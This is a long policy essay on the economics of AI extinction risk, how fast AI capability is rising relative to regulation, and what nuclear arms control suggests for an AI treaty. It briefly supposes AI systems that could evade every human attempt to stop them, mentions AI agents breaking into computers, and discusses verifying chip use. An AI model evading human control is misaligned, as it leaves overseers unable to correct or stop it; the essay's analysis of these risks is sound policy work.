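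Two people who agree about everything AI will do can still disagree about whether to accept a 33% chance of extinction. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does as people get richer.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones noted that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, he argued, comparable spending could be worthwhile. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of output a year (about $300 billion for the United States) makes sense even with no weight on future generations. In his main version, the figure is above 8%.

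The pandemic is only a partial guide, because people could see COVID-19 killing their neighbours and knew that staying at home slowed its spread. With AI, even a government willing to spend $300 billion would struggle to find enough measures it knew would work. Jones's model includes diminishing returns to spending, but there are no data on how quickly they set in for AI safety.

### Why governments spend so little

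In a lecture on 21 May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, suggested five reasons why governments spend too little on preventing extinction. They include countries free-riding on each other's efforts and future generations having no say in today's politics. The Australian Treasury published the lecture as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

Developers also profit more from capability than from safeguards, so economies tend to produce dangerous capabilities faster than protection against them. Leigh proposes changing the mix of innovation rather than stopping it, by slowing the development of the most dangerous capabilities and paying for more safety research.

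Leigh also argues that governments may underestimate the risk because they have no record of human extinctions to count, as they do with house fires. They could equally overestimate it, as Narayanan and Kapoor think most forecasters do. Leigh considers an underestimate the worse mistake because, if it led to extinction, nobody would survive to correct it.

The last cause is political. Ministers can't easily take credit for a disaster that didn't happen, and individual voters have little reason to study a danger they can hardly influence. Leigh points out that governments had plenty of warning from SARS, Ebola and several other outbreaks before COVID-19, yet many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment in early 2020.

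That example also shows a limit to what a treaty could achieve. A country that stockpiles masks keeps most of the benefit, so free-riding can't explain why rich countries had so few. Treating AI regulation as a global public good would address the part of the shortage of regulation that comes from free-riding, but governments that joined an agreement would still have to persuade voters to pay for preventing disasters that never happen.

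### Risks that come back

Bostrom's calculation, in which a tiny reduction in risk is worth many millions of lives, assumes that humanity will probably have a very long future if it survives the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If each later century is also dangerous, humanity is less likely to have that long future, so surviving this century is worth less than Bostrom's calculation implies.

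In Thorstad's basic model, every century that people survive has the value *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century. If that risk recurred every century, the future would be worth five centuries of value on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six. The gain from making one century perfectly safe is exactly one century's worth of value whatever the recurring risk is, which may be a great deal but isn't astronomical.

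Supporters of Bostrom's view reply that the present is unusually dangerous, and that the risk will fall once people learn to control AI and other new technologies. The value of prevention depends heavily on whether the risk falls. If it stays at one in six per century, cutting it by 0.1 percentage points this century is worth about seven months. If it falls to one in 1,000 in every later century, the same cut is worth a century. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for such a fall.

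His model gives supporters of joint regulation a reason to prefer lasting institutions to a temporary pause. Halving the risk in every century, from one in six to one in 12, would raise the expected future from five centuries to 11. But few international institutions have lasted even one century, and none is guaranteed to last for many.

Thorstad's objection weakens arguments that AI regulation matters more than everything else because trillions of people might live later. It doesn't affect the $3.4 trillion figure, which counts only people alive now.

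### The pull of tiny probabilities

Multiplying a very large value by a very small probability can lead to strange decisions. On Bostrom's conservative figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a project with a one-in-10-billion chance of preventing extinction would save a million lives on average. A government that followed this reasoning would choose that project over a hospital programme certain to save 100,000 people. Almost anyone who proposed a way to prevent a speculative extinction risk could then claim the whole budget.

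Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. But any such level is arbitrary, and people could end up ignoring a large danger if they divided it into many small ones. Counting only people alive now is a simpler way to keep tiny probabilities from justifying huge spending. At $10 million per life, a one-in-10-billion reduction in extinction risk is worth $340,000 to the United States, which might pay for a couple of researchers.

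The estimates from researchers and forecasters are far too high for this objection to justify dismissing the danger itself. The objection applies better to individual policies. Even if the total risk is 5%, a new reporting form may change it by less than one in a billion, so its supporters can't justify the form by citing the 5%. They need some reason to think that the form would prevent a disaster.

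### Deaths from delay

Regulation that slows AI could also lead to more deaths. Soon after asking its panel about catastrophes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about benefits. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The experts also expected Americans' life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid.

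If a delay costs 1.15 million lives, it has to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.014 percentage points to save as many people as it kills:

$$\frac{1.15 \text{ million}}{8.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.014\%$$

If AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to about six million avoidable deaths, and would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to be justified. A few weeks of testing before each release could quite easily reduce the risk enough to justify the shorter delay. A 20-year ban on superintelligence might lead to 120 million avoidable deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could accept that, but the median superforecaster of 2022 could not, having put the total risk below 1.5%.

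Experts on the same panel also put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, the extra four percentage points amount to more than 30 million expected deaths. Even if rapid progress saved 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases from 2031 to 2050, it would save 23 million in total. The comparison is rough because it multiplies medians from separate questions and omits cancer and heart disease, from which AI might save many more people.

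Governments could also prevent these deaths by paying for more clinics and existing medicines now, whatever they decide about frontier AI. Many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference to the three diseases in the near term, because people die of them mainly in poor places with too little health care.

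## Is AI developing faster than governments can regulate it?

Regulation can prevent a disaster only if it takes effect before developers build the system that would cause it, and many people doubt that governments can act in time. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September cited warnings that AI progress could outpace the capacity to manage its risks.

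The claim is that AI's capabilities, uses and dangers are changing faster than legislatures can pass laws, regulators can learn what they need to know, and agencies can enforce the rules. Governments can keep up in some of these respects but not others. For example, the European Union's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026. To reduce the risk of extinction, regulators most need to know what the leading companies' newest systems can do, because people could begin to lose control of a system before it is released.

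### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments could easily change it, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example. American drivers could buy it from 1923, and some doctors warned about it almost immediately, but they couldn't yet show that exhaust fumes harmed the public. By the 1970s, when the United States began to phase it out, refineries and car engines depended on it. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

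The EU's AI Act shows one side of the dilemma, which is that early rules can miss later developments. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the final law has a chapter on general-purpose models that governments and the European Parliament added during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). If they had passed the original text quickly, the law would have lacked that chapter. Waiting also has risks, because nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded.

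Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct. This is sensible for most technologies, but nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction. The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds, because a danger can become visible while control is still feasible. Frontier AI may be at that stage now. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can break into other people's computers, and only a handful of companies can build the most capable models. How long this stage lasts depends on how fast the technology develops.

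### How fast capability is rising

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to their results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

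METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as how long an AI system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most jobs are messier than the tests, in which people have little background knowledge of the task, like a new employee, and a computer can check the answers automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, but those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

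Statisticians have also tested the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Although the doubling is real, some doublings are therefore bigger advances than others. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

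The horizon may also overstate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Even a 33-fold gap would close in about 18 months if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months. If the lower figures are right, regulators would have about that much more time, or longer if Naam is right that the gap is widening.

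### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, after a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. The main measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

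METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The blogger nostalgebraist offers an alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress may have done the same a year later, in which case the speedup was a single step and needn't lead to further acceleration. The lower figure of 1.4 for all companies fits this explanation quite well. The evidence that Anthropic redacted might rule it out, but outsiders can't tell.

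The difference matters because AI that speeds up AI research could keep shortening the doubling time. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the overall rate of progress. Progress also comes from more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Since each new idea is harder to find than the last, Cotra's final guess was about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times, although people are often poor judges of how much a tool has helped them.

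OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. A language model learns by predicting text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

*N* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

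OpenAI may only have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so a regulator who had watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress between them.

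These measures all show rapid improvement despite their different weaknesses, though none of them measures danger. The evidence that AI is improving quickly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has begun to speed up its own development.

### What governments did in the meantime

The EU's AI Act is the slowest example. The EU proposed it in April 2021 and published the final law more than three years later, in July 2024, with duties that would apply in stages. Companies were supposed to meet the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, by August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that deadline, and the European Parliament adopted the proposal about seven months later, in June 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the new deadline is 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems.

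Legal scholar Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels only "bought (itself) more time". But the delay doesn't affect the duties on general-purpose models, which are more relevant to extinction. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes how the same amendment also expanded the Act's restrictions on harmful uses, including sexual deepfakes made without consent. Legislators can evidently add a narrow prohibition quickly when the harm is obvious.

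American states moved faster. California's governor signed its frontier AI law in September 2025, less than nine months after a senator introduced the bill, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans and normally report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports, but it was not due to take effect until January 2027. California moved quickly partly because its legislature had already debated and passed the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

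The US federal government has moved quickly both to regulate AI and to undo regulation. In October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT appeared, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In his UN speech of September 2026, he said the United States would watch AI closely through the Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The accord he signed with AI companies a week later remains voluntary.

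China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. They mainly covered chatbots and other services offered to the public. A general AI law has taken much longer, even though China's leaders don't have to win over an opposition party. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023, but on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'".

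### Ten doublings in three years

A law that takes three years spans ten doublings at METR's latest rate, so the time horizon would grow about a thousandfold:

$$2^{36/3.6} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

The same formula gives the growth that would occur if a new law took as long as each of the existing ones.

| Rule | Proposed | Takes effect | Months | Growth in time horizon at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
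| China's generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 2 times |
| California's frontier law | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 10 times |
| New York's frontier law | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 70 times |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 18,000 times |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 4 million times |

The larger numbers are not forecasts. A thousand times 27 hours is about 14 years of full-time work for one person, which could conceivably be a single project. Four million times 27 hours is more than 50,000 years, and it is hard to think of a task that long that people couldn't divide among themselves. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and at that rate it would grow about 35-fold in three years rather than a thousandfold.

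Even a real thousandfold increase in the horizon would not mean a thousandfold increase in danger. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a 1% risk of extinction can grow at most a hundredfold. Danger also depends on what an AI system tends to do, who can use it, and how well people can detect and stop it. Better models could improve some of those defences. But the risk might barely change through nine doublings and jump at the tenth, if AI then became able to evade every human attempt to stop it. The calculation shows that a legislature can't assume the AI it studied when drafting a law will resemble the AI that exists when the law takes effect.

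### Reasons to doubt the claim

People usually adopt a technology more slowly than engineers improve it, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology. A hospital may take years to approve, buy and learn to use a system that already exists. This delay gives regulators time to deal with harms that come from widespread use, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. It helps much less with loss of control, because developers use their best models internally before releasing them.

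Outsiders see this internal progress late. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but the internal models make that view hard to maintain. Developers may notice late too. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. The company's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A regulator who relied on Anthropic's report would not have known of this possibility.

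Regulators can act sooner under existing general laws than under new ones. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company took the service offline in Italy for about a month and made changes. The authority used a privacy law that the EU had passed in 2016 without chatbots in mind. But no comparable general law limits the danger of the models that companies may train.

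Legislators can also write the purpose of a rule into law and let experts update the details. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can change that number, and the European Parliament and member governments normally have three months to object, which is less than one doubling time. Under California's law, a state agency likewise recommends updates to the law's definitions every year. Letting experts update the details is the best way to keep up with AI, provided that they have something reliable to measure.

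That condition is hard to meet. Training computation becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects such improvements. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies could game such a limit or shift effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. In May 2026 METR also warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it had to develop harder ones. An expert agency would therefore need a legal right to see unreleased models and data, and staff who keep inventing tests.

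A government that hurries can make a bad rule that lasts for decades. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every steam-powered road vehicle with a red flag. It later relaxed the rule, but drivers of light motor cars still needed somebody walking in front until 1896. A hasty AI law might require a test that soon becomes meaningless, or burden small companies while failing to cover the dangerous ones. An expiry date would make legislators review the law, but it would also give companies a regular opportunity to lobby for a weaker one.

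AI is improving faster than governments normally pass comprehensive laws, but narrower laws can take less than a year, so the legislative record supports a weaker claim than the one people usually make. Where there are still no binding rules, as at the federal level in the United States, the main reason is that leaders don't want them, so faster procedures won't help much.

### Faster rules and global rules

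If AI is developing faster than governments can regulate it, they have a reason to regulate faster, but its speed alone is not a reason to regulate globally. Agreement among 190 countries usually takes longer than agreement within one, although governments concluded the ozone treaty quite quickly. A country that needs rules soon would often do better to pass its own law first and seek common standards afterwards.

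The UN's response has been typically slow. An advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI in September 2024. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel warned of catastrophic damage in June 2026, 21 months after the recommendation, which is enough time for almost six doublings at the current rate. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments discuss AI policy, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, but the panel could still speed up national regulation because governments without their own experts can use its assessments.

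A better argument for international agreement is that regulation may arrive in time only if countries delay the most capable systems. The countries that host frontier developers would have to do this together, since none wants to fall behind alone. This supports a deal between the United States and China that includes any other country that could soon build such systems. The delay could begin before the rest of the world signs.

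Many voters would probably welcome a delay. In October 2026, AP-NORC published an American poll titled "Most adults think AI is developing too fast". But 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections, so worry about the pace evidently coexists with considerable use. People who say AI is moving too fast may also have jobs, schools or deepfakes in mind, and they could want a state law, an act of Congress or a treaty with China.

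## What the control of nuclear weapons shows

People who want a treaty on AI often point out that governments have controlled a dangerous technology before. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, made this point in TIME. The nuclear precedent is encouraging in some ways, but the first and most ambitious plan to control nuclear weapons failed completely, and later arrangements were much narrower.

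### The plan of 1946

In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that no country should own the means of making atomic bombs. Under their plan, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a UN authority would own every uranium mine and refinery and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The advisers thought inspection alone would be too weak, because an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, any other plant would be a violation. The authority would also spread its facilities among many countries, so that none would have a monopoly if the arrangement collapsed.

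Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He told the UN's new atomic energy commission on 14 June that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to stop countries from using their Security Council veto to escape it. His version also returned mining and refining to private companies. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, but the first stage was a survey of Soviet uranium.

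Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months, violators would face penalties under their own national laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to disarm first. In December the American plan got ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it.

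The plan failed partly because of the order of its steps. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, noted that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. The plan also failed because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed much else about the Soviet Union to a hostile power. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both sides.

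Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials expected their monopoly on the bomb to last for years, although two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that a deal was possible or desirable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

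Each government mainly feared that restraint would leave it vulnerable to the other, which is a problem of trust and timing rather than free-riding. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it froze the current ranking of countries, because China would have good reason to see it as a way to preserve America's lead.

Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless take some encouragement from the episode. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, the only country with the atomic bomb, officially proposed giving it up. They think a spectacular technology and a sense of international crisis can make extreme proposals respectable for a while. The support may not last, and in this case some of it was cynical from the beginning.

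### The bargain that followed

Governments later tried to limit who had the bomb, and offered civilian nuclear technology in return. In a 1953 speech, President Eisenhower promised to share this technology with countries that gave up the idea of building weapons. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes this exchange as the beginning of the worldwide spread of reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote the technology and check that nobody misused it.

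The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, made the exchange general. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they have a right to civilian nuclear technology. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

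In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. Today nine do: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the difference between his figure and today's doesn't show how many countries the treaty kept from getting the bomb.

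Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb, so their restraint is little evidence that the treaty worked. Some of those that could have built one, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection instead. The United States also put heavy pressure on allies not to build weapons, and twice made Taiwan stop secret weapons work. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

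Some evidence favours the treaty. In "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that states with no interest in the bomb were more likely to join. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But the correction depends on estimating what governments privately wanted, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The treaty probably helped, alongside alliances, threats and the difficulty of making a bomb.

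### How inspectors account for plutonium

The IAEA's basic method resembles a bank audit. A plant declares how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors check whether the amounts add up:

$$M = B + R - S - E$$

*M* is the material unaccounted for, *B* is the stock at the beginning of the period, *R* is what the plant received, *S* is what it shipped out, and *E* is the stock that inspectors find at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

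The agency counts 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. Measurement alone can't easily do this in a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists environmental sampling and satellite imagery among the agency's tools.

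Accounting for declared material doesn't reveal a secret plant. In the 1980s Iraq, a member of the treaty, allowed regular inspections of its declared sites while it worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. The agency discovered the full programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments responded by drafting an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium.

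Inspectors in North Korea detected a violation but couldn't stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violator to the Security Council but can't punish one, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto a penalty, a power Baruch had wanted to remove.

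### What Washington and Moscow could count

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their arsenals in 1972, after each had enough weapons to survive a first strike and destroy the other. They limited missile launchers because satellites could photograph silos, so neither country had to admit inspectors. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

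Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit that number. Both sides went on fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing even though they mostly obeyed the treaty. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concedes that these agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals, but argues that they prepared the way for later ones that did.

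The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further by banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's territory. A complete ban was easier to check than a numerical limit because finding one missile was enough to prove a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) cites this treaty as an example of better verification making possible an agreement that governments could not have reached before.

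The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. But the United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Verification helped while both governments wanted limits, but it couldn't ensure that they would continue to want them.

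### Who supplied the good, and on what terms

Fewer nuclear weapons and a lower risk of nuclear war benefit even countries that never signed a treaty, so they fit the definition of a global public good. But governments supplied them through what looks more like a bargain between great powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

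Others joined partly for benefits that the suppliers could withhold, such as reactors, fuel and military protection, which are selective incentives in Olson's sense. They also joined because their neighbours did. Argentina and Brazil had been working on enrichment outside the treaty, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Each was willing to hold back if it could see that the other was doing the same.

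The treaty is unequal because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, and India has always refused to join it. The five promised to work towards disarmament, but more than half a century later all of them still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning the weapons entirely, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Hatz notes that critics also object that proposals for a "club" of advanced AI states are unequal.

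A bargain among great powers can therefore supply a global public good, but other countries may become safer without having much say in the terms. For a country like Kenya, that may still be better than waiting for a fair treaty that never comes.

### Uranium and chips

Whether this experience can guide AI policy depends on how similar the two technologies are.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
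|---|---|---|
| **Scarce input** | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| **Detection** | Tests shake the ground, and materials leave radioactive traces | Large data centres are visible, but software isn't |
| **Copying** | Each bomb needs its own material | A finished model can be copied almost for free |
| **Ownership** | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| **Civilian value** | Electricity, medicine and research | Useful in most parts of the economy |
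| **Where the danger begins** | Mainly with use | Possibly with creation |

The first row is the most favourable to an AI treaty. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy relies on well-defined techniques and on materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory these processors need. A coalition of governments could monitor all of these factories.

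AI compares least favourably with nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. Someone who steals a trained model can skip the expensive training run that chip controls are meant to prevent, whereas someone with a stolen bomb design still needs plutonium. Running the model still takes chips, but many fewer than training it. An agreement about chips would therefore also have to require developers to guard their models.

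In the 1940s a government could restrict atomic research without disrupting many businesses. Limits on AI would disrupt more, because private companies own it and banks, hospitals and shops use it. The chemical weapons agreement that Üzümcü's organisation enforces is a closer precedent in this respect. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants because many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But its investigators also found that Syria's forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined, so inspecting private industry did not stop a government determined to cheat.

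Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference that helps explain why the superpowers eventually accepted limits. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its security. Nobody yet knows of a point beyond which more capable AI would stop being useful to an army or an economy, so a government may never feel it has enough.

The last row matters most for extinction. A bomb in storage doesn't choose a target, and the main way of preventing nuclear war has been to convince leaders that using one would be suicidal. This also works for the danger that a government will use AI as a weapon, but not for loss of control, where the disaster could begin during training or testing without any leader deciding to attack. If creating a system is itself dangerous, an agreement has to apply earlier than nuclear treaties do. But a government gains nothing from a system it can't control,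 so governments that believed in the danger would have less reason to cheat than they have with bombs.

That belief is much weaker than it was in 1946. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while the AI incidents of 2026 caused little physical harm. Many critics of the analogy make this point, and also argue that AI changes too fast for an institution like the IAEA. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it also shows which policies are unlikely to work. That is a fair defence of studying history, but it gives little support to copying the IAEA, since a useful comparison could still show that the copy would fail.

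### Finding the chips

To enforce an agreement that limits AI training, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job into tracking new chips from the factory, finding existing undeclared chips, and making sure that declared chips aren't used for anything forbidden. They think enforcement would break down first at finding undeclared chips.

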